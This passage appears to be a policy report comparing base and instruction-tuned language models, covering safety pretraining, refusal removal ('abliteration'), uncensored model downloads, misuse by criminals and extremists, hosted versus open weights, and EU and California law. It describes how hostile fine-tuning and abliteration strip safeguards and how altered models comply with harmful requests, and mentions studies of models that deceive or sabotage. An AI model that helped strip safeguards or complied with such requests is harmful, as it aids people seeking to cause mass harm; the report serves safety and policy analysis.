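Filtering has a poorer record when the aim is to make a model less willing to cause harm. *Safety Pretraining* scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different data mixtures. It then instruction-tuned each model with safety examples and afterwards trained it on school mathematics. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after both stages.

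| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| With harmful pages rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6% |
| Also with dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Also with moral lessons based on harmful pages | 20.0% |
| Also with warning tags in harmful text | about 8% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model worse. The paper argues that this happened because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. O'Brien and colleagues accept this explanation for dispositions but not for knowledge. A model can agree to a harmful request without any special knowledge, but it can't state an obscure fact that it has never seen and can't work out.

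The full method also changed the base model before any instruction tuning. Harmful prompts written as passages to complete succeeded 44% of the time on the ordinary base model and 11% of the time on the one with safety pretraining. These tests measure whether a model produces harmful text, not whether the text would help anyone cause harm.

*Beyond Safe Data* uses a different method called safety reflection. A classifier reads each pretraining document in short segments and adds a safe or unsafe label after each one. The document ends after an unsafe segment. The model learns to predict these labels along with the text, so it tends to label its own writing and stop when the writing becomes harmful. The researchers then used the same kind of label in instruction tuning. When they supplied the start of a harmful answer, or searched for prompts that would get past refusals, the resulting model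 complied less often than either an ordinary model or the safety-pretrained one.

Other researchers have tried to teach models to behave well more broadly. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding text about well-behaved AI systems improves a model's own choices. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests this idea on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents in which an AI behaves well, another on the same number in which an AI behaves badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

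On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on good behaviour scored best and the copy trained on bad behaviour scored worst, as expected. In ordinary chats, those two copies mostly scored alike, and at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When acting as agents, all three copies had about the same average score. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may simply have made AI behaviour more prominent to the model.

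This is evidence against only one kind of document for alignment mid-training. Anthropic had better results with mid-training based on a specification of how a model should behave, followed by fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. The combination beat fine-tuning alone at every number of examples tested, from 1,250 to 80,000. Both companies were studying how models behave when they could deceive or sabotage, not whether they help a user who asks for something dangerous.

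### What survives retraining

Retraining a downloaded model for a harmless purpose, such as adapting it to a company's own documents, can accidentally weaken a safeguard that an attacker would try to remove deliberately.

The dispositions hold up fairly well against harmless retraining. The models in the Safety Pretraining table had already been trained on school mathematics when they were tested, and with the full method only about 8% of requests succeeded. That figure may be higher when someone runs a downloaded model, because they can leave out the special way of generating text that steers away from the warning tags. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that the tags are much less effective without it.

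Hostile retraining defeats both methods when the model's weights are open. In tests for *Beyond Safe Data*, retraining on harmful examples raised the success rate of harmful requests above 75% for the safety-pretrained model, about as high as for an ordinary one. With safety reflection, the rate was only 7% when the developer controlled the retraining, as it could with a hosted model. The developer mixed a few safety examples into the data and added a marker to each prompt that triggered the reflection. Without these measures, as with open weights, the rate was 79.5%. Even after harmless retraining, the rate was 20.75% without the measures, compared with zero with them.

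OpenAI's test of alignment mid-training was weaker because it didn't include an attempt to undo the effect. Ordinary reasoning training still removed most of the differences, so there is little reason to expect the effect to survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the base model lasts longer than adding safeguards after pretraining. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on general encyclopedia text, the models' scores on dangerous biology didn't change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. They then retrained the filtered models on the biology documents they had used to build the blocklist, which are close to the best material an attacker could want. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier post-training safeguards had usually failed within a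 few hundred steps.

The 300 million tokens are less than 0.1% of what the models originally trained on. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate from this result that the computing needed to recover the knowledge would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, but they expect the data to be harder to obtain. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and those cover only relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. A beginner would struggle to assemble a dataset of actual dangerous knowledge, and an expert who could do it has less need of the model.

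Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on a case where the data is freely available. They studied protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences by predicting hidden parts of them. These models have no chat stage in which to teach refusals, so developers have relied on filtering the training data instead. They pretrained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the training data.

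Filtering worked better as the models grew. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and agreement was scored from −1 to 1. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins by 0.196, but the filtered model's by only 0.071. On other proteins, the filtered model improved almost as much as the unfiltered one. However, the loss on viral proteins was mostly in one family, the retroviruses.

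Retraining on the missing sequences, which are public, almost entirely restored performance. It used at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the pretraining amount, and cost under $80 in computing even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size and could become an obstacle for much larger models, but the largest one tested is small by current standards. Training on measurements of non-viral proteins also recovered part of the lost ability, so further training may weaken a filter in this field even when nobody is trying to undo it.

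The published scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro are for the released model, without any retraining. Moonshot's uncut version, which has the same design but trained on hacking data, reaches 90.5%, so someone with similar data could probably regain much of the lost 9.5 points. Retraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would cost far more than retraining one with 7 billion, but an attacker may not bother, because the released model already solves 81% of the tasks.

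## For which users and forms of access the boundary holds

How much the line between base and tuned models protects anyone depends on who is using the model and whether they have its weights. A student asking a chatbot for help with an essay, a teenager trying to get it to describe a bomb, and a criminal group with its own servers can all use the same model and face very different obstacles.

### The argument that the distinction gives no protection

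The case against the distinction runs as follows:

1. The knowledge needed for serious harm is already in the base model.
2. Refusal training leaves it there.
3. Anyone with the weights can undo the refusals cheaply.
4. People who would do serious harm will take the trouble to undo them.
5. Therefore, a tuned model is no safer to release than its base model.

The claim that the knowledge is already in the base model fails if the developer filtered it out of the pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology. It is also partly false for hacking, because post-training can add a lot of skill. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can now download. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis of the release, quotes the company as saying it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Axios' *A Chinese lab's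 new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that this training included practice at finding security flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in software, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This objection therefore succeeds, but it doesn't support the view that tuned models are safer, because the tuned model is the one with the added skill.

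Most of the evidence indicates that refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. The best objection is that removing the refusals may damage the model. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article about terrorist misuse from the group Tech Against Terrorism, notes that altered models can perform measurably worse and that removal is less certain to work on the largest ones. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, retrained small models on harmful examples, with and without a method that protects refusals. The unprotected models scored about 10 points lower on a programming test. Such losses make an altered model less useful without making it safe.

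Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports on Anthropic's tests of a much stronger model, GLM-5.3. The model wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. Because the tests were separate, they don't show how often the altered version's exploits would work.

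Removing refusals is cheap. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a case in which researchers cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1% for less than $200. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that the newer ones were not consistently more resistant to having their refusals removed.

Size is a more serious obstacle. Kimi K3, for example, is far too large for a home computer. But once one person or company has altered such a model, they can host it for everyone else. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a report from Taiwan, a start-up released a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed on 31 August 2026, 17 days after Z.ai announced the model. It is aimed at developers frustrated by the caution of mainstream models. The premise that removal is cheap therefore holds despite both objections,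 but only for models whose weights are public.

The last premise assumes that people who want to do serious harm can get past the refusals. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that lack of capability has historically held back extremists planning mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motivation has. Someone who can't build a weapon may also be unable to alter a language model. This objection is good if would-be attackers have to remove the refusals themselves, but much weaker if they can download a model someone else has altered. It doesn't apply to a skilled group.

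Klempner's point can also support the opposite conclusion. If lack of skill holds most extremists back, they have the most to gain from a patient, knowledgeable assistant. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The count doesn't show how many of the people involved used altered models, or whether they could have managed without AI.

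The argument is therefore strong for a skilled group that has a tuned model's weights. It fails for hosted models, because their users can't alter the weights, and it is weaker for people who don't know how to get an altered copy.

### Small obstacles and casual misuse

The opposing argument is that most people use software as it comes, so a model's default behaviour determines most of what happens when millions of people use it, whatever an expert could make it do.

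The best evidence comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of how people in the criminal underground use AI, based on a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages. Most of those who had adopted AI were using mainstream products rather than tools built for crime, and the researchers found encouraging signs that safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm. Beginners gained little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts already in circulation. Those who benefited were mostly skilled already and used AI for ordinary programming tasks such as checking for errors.

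The study deliberately left out organised crime groups and governments, which are more likely to have the skills to alter a model. It also appeared in March 2026, before GLM-5.3. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the release of GLM-5.2 removed most of the friction for attackers who want to use AI agents, and expects an underground market in access to such models. That is a forecast, but the start-up's version of GLM-5.3 shows that a legal market now exists.

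Hughes and colleagues also describe how, in early 2026, users of Grok, the AI model built into the social network X, generated sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent. They needed no special skill, because the service put few restrictions on sexual content. Grok's image generator is not a language model, but the case supports the general point that many people will misuse a tool if doing so takes no effort.

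*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), a survey of models with their safeguards removed, reports a similar pattern. Until late 2025, making such models required some understanding of how a language model works. Then a free tool automated the process. The average number of newly altered models rose from about 89 to about 338 a month, and the number of people or groups making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

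The survey also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend these models. The number of new ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate before the removal tool came out, around the time a popular program for running models at home had matured. About 43% of the applications mention that program in their instructions, while only 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Convenience seems to have mattered more to application developers than the number of altered models available.

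10a Labs used a language model to classify the applications and labelled a quarter of them explicitly malicious, but nobody checked the model's accuracy against human judgements. Most of the rest were chatbots, document tools and other programs with both harmless and harmful uses.

So small obstacles do deter people, but they can disappear without any change to the models. They are also easy to get past, often with a fairly simple lie. Tech Against Terrorism put the same harmful requests to 27 models, varying the reason the user gave. The models complied with 17% of requests when the user openly said they wanted to cause harm, and with 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher.

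### How widely people download altered models

Published counts of altered models vary because they measure different things. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 for July, based on three labels that people attach to such models. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, had counted 11,598 "uncensored" models a year earlier, but 8,647 of these were compressed copies. The remaining 2,950 or so are fairly close in number to the 3,471 original models that 10a Labs found by March 2026.

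Download counts are a better guide to how much people use models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found that people had downloaded 8,608 altered models 43.1 million times by September 2025. One ordinary tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads. The altered models made up about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face. These figures support the claim that most people use models as their developers released them.

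The absolute download numbers are still large. *what does abliteration actually cost*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives about 216,000 downloads for one altered version of Qwen3.5-27B. A listing on Hugging Face shows 437,000 for an altered Gemma 4 model. There may be fewer users than downloads, because someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time. But even if the average user had downloaded the Gemma model 20 times, more than 20,000 people would have it.

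In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 20 of these altered models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered ones. The total number of downloads is less certain. The researcher found the models partly by searching for words such as "roleplay", so the total may include some that still refuse, and 9.7% of the models had no download figures.

When that study was done, few people could use an altered model without running it themselves. In October 2025, OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many hosted models, offered 529 models, only one of which was uncensored. This obstacle seems to be getting smaller too, since the start-up is selling a version of GLM-5.3.

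### Harm that nobody intended

Tuning can also protect people who aren't trying to misuse a model. A base model continues whatever text it gets, so a harmless prompt that resembles an angry forum thread may produce abusive text. Preference training can make this less likely, as it did for GPT-2, but tuning that only teaches a model to follow instructions may not, as with InstructGPT.

The danger is greater for someone in distress. If a person writes to a base model about wanting to hurt themselves, it might continue with a kind reply, more of the despairing message, or a cruel comment from an invented stranger, since all of these appear on the web. A tuned model is at least predicting what a helpful assistant would say, and its developer can train it to respond with care.

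Tuned models don't always do this well. NPR notes that some parents have accused chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves. Those chatbots were presumably tuned, since all the popular ones are, so the comparison is between a tuned model with imperfect safeguards and a base model with none.

A tuned model whose refusals have been removed may be worse than either a base model or an unaltered tuned model. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, told NPR that some of these altered models respond with bubbly enthusiasm to a plan to make a bomb. He worries about how this might affect someone with no other social contact. Removing refusals evidently leaves the friendly, encouraging manner that post-training gave the model, which a base model seldom keeps up for long. Hunter's account is one expert's observation and doesn't measure harm, but it fits what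 refusal training is known to change.

One start-up sells security professionals models with most refusals removed, but the models still won't write about self-harm, according to 商傳媒. The company seems to recognise that some refusals are needed to protect vulnerable users, which suggests that these serve a different purpose from the ones it dropped.

### Four ways to provide a model

The table compares four arrangements. It shows what protects ordinary users from accidental harm and, for the other two groups, what hinders misuse.

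| Arrangement | Ordinary user | Casual misuser | Skilled group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted tuned model | Assistant's manner, refusals, filters | Refusals, filters, the risk of a ban | Monitoring, identity checks, no access to weights |
| Hosted base model | Filters, if the host has them | Rambling output, filters, the risk of a ban | Monitoring, identity checks, no access to weights |
| Open tuned weights | Assistant's manner, refusals | Refusals, until they find an altered copy | Cost of computing |
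| Open base weights beside open tuned weights | The same, if they choose the tuned version | The same | The same |

The last column is the same for both hosted models. A skilled group can get good answers from a base model by giving it a few examples, and can often get round a tuned model's refusals with clever prompts. In both cases the main obstacle is the host, which can see what the group is doing and cut off its access. OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

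AISI points out that publishing the weights permanently removes all of this, along with the developer's ability to fix weak safeguards or withdraw the model. So a hosted base model with no refusals may offer more protection against a skilled group than a downloadable model that refuses nearly everything. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats the public release of weights as the critical boundary on the spectrum from closed to open models.

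The experiments by Tian and colleagues show that a defence against harmful training can depend on who controls the weights. Some companies let customers train a hosted model on their own data, which gives customers a way to undo its refusals. When the researchers trained three small models on 300 harmful examples, between 97% and 98% of harmful requests on one cybersecurity test succeeded. Their defence, in which the host adds a little safety training to the customer's, cut the success rate by an average of 72 percentage points across several tests. But it works only because the host runs the training, and someone with the weights could train the model without it.

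Hosting a model protects people only if the host uses its control over the model. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 as a hosted service, where the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot tested 23 open-weight models and four closed ones, and found no clear difference in how the two groups responded as released. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. For people who use a model as released, the quality of its safety training matters more than whether its weights are public.

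A casual misuser falls somewhere in between. A hosted service can ban them after a few alarming requests, while a downloaded model lets them try as often as they like. But someone who gives up after one refusal will probably behave much the same with either. Open tuned weights protect against this person as long as finding and running an altered copy seems like too much trouble.

### The risk added by base weights

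Marginal risk is the usual measure of how much danger a developer adds by publishing a base model when the tuned model's weights are already public. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as the extent to which a release raises or lowers a risk relative to existing alternatives. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the added risk is minimal when those alternatives are already cheap and easy to get.

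For a skilled group, the obvious alternative is the tuned model with its refusals removed. Let *T* be the chance of a useful harmful answer from the best model the group can make from the tuned weights, and *B* the chance from the best one it can make from the base weights on the same budget. The group will use whichever is better, so publishing the base weights adds

$$\Delta=\max(B,T)-T=\max(0,\,B-T)$$

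Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing the instruction-tuned model's refusals gives the group a model that is useful 57% of the time, while training the base model gives them one that is useful 40% of the time. The base weights then add nothing, because they would help only if they were the better starting point.

That could happen if developers learned to make refusals much harder to remove. If *T* fell to 15% and *B* stayed at 40%, the base weights would add 25 percentage points, and publishing them would undo most of the benefit of the stronger refusals. The claim that base weights add little risk therefore depends on tuned models being easy to alter. That is broadly true today, though Young found that some newer models kept considerably more of their refusals than their predecessors did after the same effort to remove them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends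 testing again whenever the post-training or the form of release changes, which would cover both a hardened tuned model and the later addition of base weights.

Base weights might also be the better starting point for someone who wants a model with a character entirely unlike an assistant's. Lin and colleagues found a chatbot that imitates Hitler, made by training a small Pythia base model on his speeches and writings. It answered nearly all of 192 hateful prompts, while two ordinary tuned models refused more than 90% of them. A tuned model might have kept slipping back into an assistant's voice, as Morris's altered version of gpt-oss sometimes did. Hateful text does harm, but writing it takes much less capability than planning an attack.

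Lin and colleagues count any model without safeguards as "uncensored", so their download figures include plain base models. Five of the ten most downloaded models in their study are base models, led by Mistral-7B-v0.1 with about 20 million downloads. Together these five have about 50 million, more than a quarter of the total for all 11,598 models. Most of these downloads probably have nothing to do with misuse, because base models are the normal starting point for research and for building specialised models.

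Criminals have used base models too. Lin and colleagues cite reports that WormGPT and EscapeGPT, two services marketed on underground forums, ran on GPT-J-6B, an early open base model. The sellers may have trained it further. Of the 52 web applications that the researchers linked to uncensored models, 18 used MythoMax-L2-13b, a model suited to role-play and storytelling, making it the most common choice. People who build such services evidently want a model that already does what their customers ask.

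### Why the tuned release is usually more dangerous

Once weights are public, the tuned model is usually more dangerous than the base model, because it is easier to use and has whatever abilities post-training added. The clearest case is GLM-5.3, since anyone who wanted its hacking skill would have had to recreate the training that produced it if Z.ai had published only the base model.

An outsider could make up part of the difference by training the base model on a small set of examples that contains no refusals. The resulting model would follow instructions, but it would lack the skill that comes from long training at finding software flaws.

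The gap is probably smaller for a task that depends mainly on obscure facts from pretraining. A beginner would still benefit from the tuned model's clearer explanations, but an expert could do without them.

Hosting makes the tuned model safer than the base model. Nobody outside the company can remove a hosted tuned model's refusals by editing its weights, so the refusals continue to deter casual misuse. With a hosted base model of the same quality, the only deterrents are the host's controls and the difficulty of using the model. The tuned version is also safer for people who download a model and never look for an altered copy.

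## How developers and laws treat base models

Developers who train a base model must decide whether to publish it and what to tell the people who download it. Regulators must decide who is responsible for it, which is harder when one company trains the model and another turns it into an assistant.

### Warnings in model cards

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, uses and limits. In 2023, Mistral AI released a 7-billion-parameter model in a base version and a tuned version. *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* describes the first as a base model that "therefore does not have any moderation mechanisms". The tuned version had none either, though a reader could easily infer from this wording that it did. Its card, *Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1*, carries the same warning, so the warning didn't help anyone choose between the two models. The card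 also expresses the company's hope that users will help it add guardrails.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests, but warned in the model card that some developers and businesses would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its hosted products. It also acknowledged that it could not withdraw the models or add protections after releasing them.

Arcee warns that TrueBase is not aligned for safety or conversation. A developer building a public chatbot on it must first train it to behave like an assistant, then add filters and monitoring. With gpt-oss, the developer mainly needs to add the filters and monitoring.

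### Which developers publish base weights

The table lists some of the main open-weight releases from 2025 and early 2026. Every developer in it also published tuned weights.

| Developer | Model | Released | Base weights published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma 3 | March 2025 | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | April 2025 | Only for models of up to 30 billion parameters |
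| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | August 2025 | No |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | Yes |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 | November 2025 | Yes |
| Arcee AI | Trinity Large | January 2026 | Yes, from two points in training |

American and Chinese developers have both released and withheld base weights, but the two that withheld them, OpenAI and Alibaba, are large companies. Raschka says that many companies now share only fine-tuned models, which suggests that others also withhold base weights.

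Moonshot offered Kimi K2's base version to researchers and builders who wanted full control over fine-tuning. Developers have said less about why they withhold base weights. Alibaba's motive was probably commercial, because it withheld only its largest base models, and a strong base model is a good starting point for a competitor's assistant. Safety is a less convincing motive when the tuned weights are already public, because releasing the base weights too usually adds little risk.

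### Why researchers want base models

Researchers need a base model to find out what post-training changed. Du and colleagues could compare where Llama stores facts before and after post-training only because Meta had published both versions.

A base model is also the cleanest starting point for training experiments. Bianchi and colleagues could measure the effect of a few hundred safety examples because their LLaMA and Falcon models had not already learned to refuse. A chat model's existing refusals would have obscured that effect.

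Post-training can also hide or distort properties that researchers want to study. Morris's altered gpt-oss, for example, reproduced passages from books, which matters for copyright and privacy. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on exam questions, meaning that when it gave an answer a 70% probability, it was right about 70% of the time. Post-training made the calibration noticeably worse.

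In 2023, Meta released the first LLaMA only as a base model and restricted the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use it commercially. Within about a week, someone posted the weights on a public forum, showing that one leak is enough to defeat this kind of restriction.

OpenAI kept its weights private and controlled access to a hosted model. In March 2023, it gave users a few days' notice that it would withdraw code-davinci-002, the base model behind some of its early GPT-3.5 assistants. Researchers objected that they would no longer be able to repeat published experiments, and OpenAI agreed to keep the model available through its research access programme. Hosting prevents users from leaking the weights, but researchers can't inspect a hosted model's activations or edit its parameters. Most of the work on refusal directions and circuits required that kind of access.

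### What counts as one model in EU law

Companies that provide general-purpose AI models have had duties under the European Union's AI Act since 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI. None of the law's main changes, as listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), alters the duties for general-purpose models.

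The EU AI Act doesn't mention base or instruction-tuned models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the Act to both. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Under the EU AI Act, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate language. A large base model passes this test because the model doesn't have to follow instructions. The Act also requires that a model be capable of performing a wide range of tasks competently. A base model may answer a question with a page of invented user names, but that is weak evidence that it fails this requirement, because a few examples in the prompt are often enough to get useful answers from it.

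The Commission considers a model's life cycle to begin at the start of its large pretraining run. Anything the same provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of that life cycle and doesn't create a new model. The three versions of Trinity Large came from one training run, so on this reading they are probably one model legally. The documents Arcee must provide for that model would cover all three versions.

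The Act places stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in this class, but the European Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason. Training a model to refuse therefore doesn't exempt the provider from the stricter duties, although the refusals can count towards its duty to reduce risk. This fits the evidence that refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. Filtering the pretraining data might help the provider's case a little more, because the Commission asks how the provider selected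 its data. But the provider must still show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and a model with no knowledge of virology could match them in everything else.

### How the EU counts computing

For the 10²⁵ threshold, a provider adds up all the computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a provider generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, it must count the computing for all 100. The provider can leave out tests of the finished model, failed experiments and the training of a separate reward model.

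A common estimate of the computing needed to train a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

In training, processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how each parameter should change takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, *N* is the number in use.

Take an invented base model with 200 billion parameters, all in use, that a company trains on 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is

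$$6\times(2\times10^{11})\times(1.5\times10^{13})=1.8\times10^{25}$$

This is above the threshold before any post-training. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. Since companies plan their computing in advance, they may know this before pretraining starts.

### When one firm publishes a base model and another tunes it

Suppose the company publishes this base model for anyone to download and makes no tuned version. A second firm fine-tunes it on two million examples of about 1,000 tokens each and releases the result under its own name.

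The first company is the provider of the base model, even if it charges nothing and uploads the weights to someone else's website. It has all the duties that apply to a model with systemic risk. Neither an open-source licence nor leaving the post-training to others reduces these duties.

The second firm's position depends on how much it changed. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act itself doesn't settle who is responsible after a modification. The European Commission treats a modifier as a new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a working test, it asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used for the original model. Here a third is 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the fine-tuning took

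$$6\times(2\times10^{11})\times(2\times10^{9})=2.4\times10^{21}$$

That is about 0.013% of the original training compute, well below one third, so by this test the second firm is not a provider of the model. It would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If the first company had not disclosed its compute and the second firm could not estimate it, the threshold would have been a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

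If the second firm runs a chatbot on its tuned model, it does become the provider of an AI system and must follow other rules. Mayer Brown explains that the provider must design the chatbot so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. The table shows the main duties, with a third column for a firm whose tuning exceeds the limit.

| Duty | Developer of the base model | Firm that tunes it lightly | Firm that uses over a third of the original computing |
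|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Yes | No | Yes |
| Document the model | Yes | No | For its changes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training data | Yes | No | For the data it added |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tell chatbot users that they are talking to an AI | Only if it runs one | If it runs one | If it runs one |

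If the first company hires the second to do the tuning, however, the work is part of the original model's life cycle, and the first company is responsible for the tuned version as well. If the first company clearly forbids use of its model in the EU, a firm that still builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider, no matter how little tuning it did.

The developer of a smaller base model would have much lighter duties. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 7.2 × 10²³ operations, which is enough for the model to count as general-purpose but well below the systemic-risk threshold. If the developer published it under a free and open-source licence and didn't charge for it, they would need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

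A licence that allows only research doesn't qualify for this exemption. A company that released a small base model to researchers on the terms Meta used for LLaMA would therefore have more paperwork than one that let anybody use it for any purpose. A company can check users' identities before they download the model and still qualify, as long as the checks don't discriminate unfairly.

### Fine-tuning under California's SB 53

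California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

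A developer could therefore use 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model that the law doesn't cover, then another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, and the law would cover the tuned model. The threshold can separate a base model from its tuned version only because tuning adds computing, whether it trains the model to refuse requests or to write software.

Under California's SB 53, developers with annual revenue below $500 million face less demanding requirements for transparency reports, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Larger developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these risks, which include expert-level help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon and events that kill or seriously injure at least 50 people. The law excludes risks from information that a model repeats in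 much the same form as a public source. This exclusion would cover a base model that recites a published text, but not one that a user has prompted to work out a new plan.

### Whether the rules follow capability or release form

Both laws base their rules mainly on capability, but they measure it by compute, which is a rough guide. Post-training can add a lot of capability, as it did for GLM-5.3, and often takes far less compute than pretraining. Distillation can also make a small model much more capable by training it on a stronger model's reasoning, yet the EU rules don't count the compute used to train the stronger model.

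The one-third test has the same problem. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly and materially changed an open-weight model's abilities with far less than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold and says it may change its approach as companies spend more on modifying models.

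Whether the stricter EU duties apply can also depend on who does the post-training, even when the final model is identical. If a company spends 9 × 10²⁴ operations on pretraining and 2 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ brings its model under those duties. If the company publishes the base model instead and another firm does the same reinforcement learning, the base model stays below the threshold and the second firm uses only 22% of the original computing. Neither company then owes the stricter duties by the working tests. The Commission could still designate the final model if it became aware of it.

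The Commission's principle and its one-third limit differ most clearly when a firm removes a model's refusals. This takes very little computing, so the firm stays far below the limit. But it could significantly change the model's systemic risk, which is one of the changes that can make a modifier a provider. The Commission calls the limit only indicative, so it could still hold the firm responsible. The start-up that sells an altered GLM-5.3 would be an obvious test case if it offered the model in Europe.

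Until the Commission does so, most of the responsibility stays with the original developer. The European Commission justifies the one-third limit partly by arguing that a developer can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk, which implies that it should foresee how smaller ones will. For a large base model, the smaller modifications include both the fine-tuning that makes it useful and the decision to leave out refusals. Foreseeing their effects would require assessments like OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, though testers of a base model would also have to do the post-training themselves.
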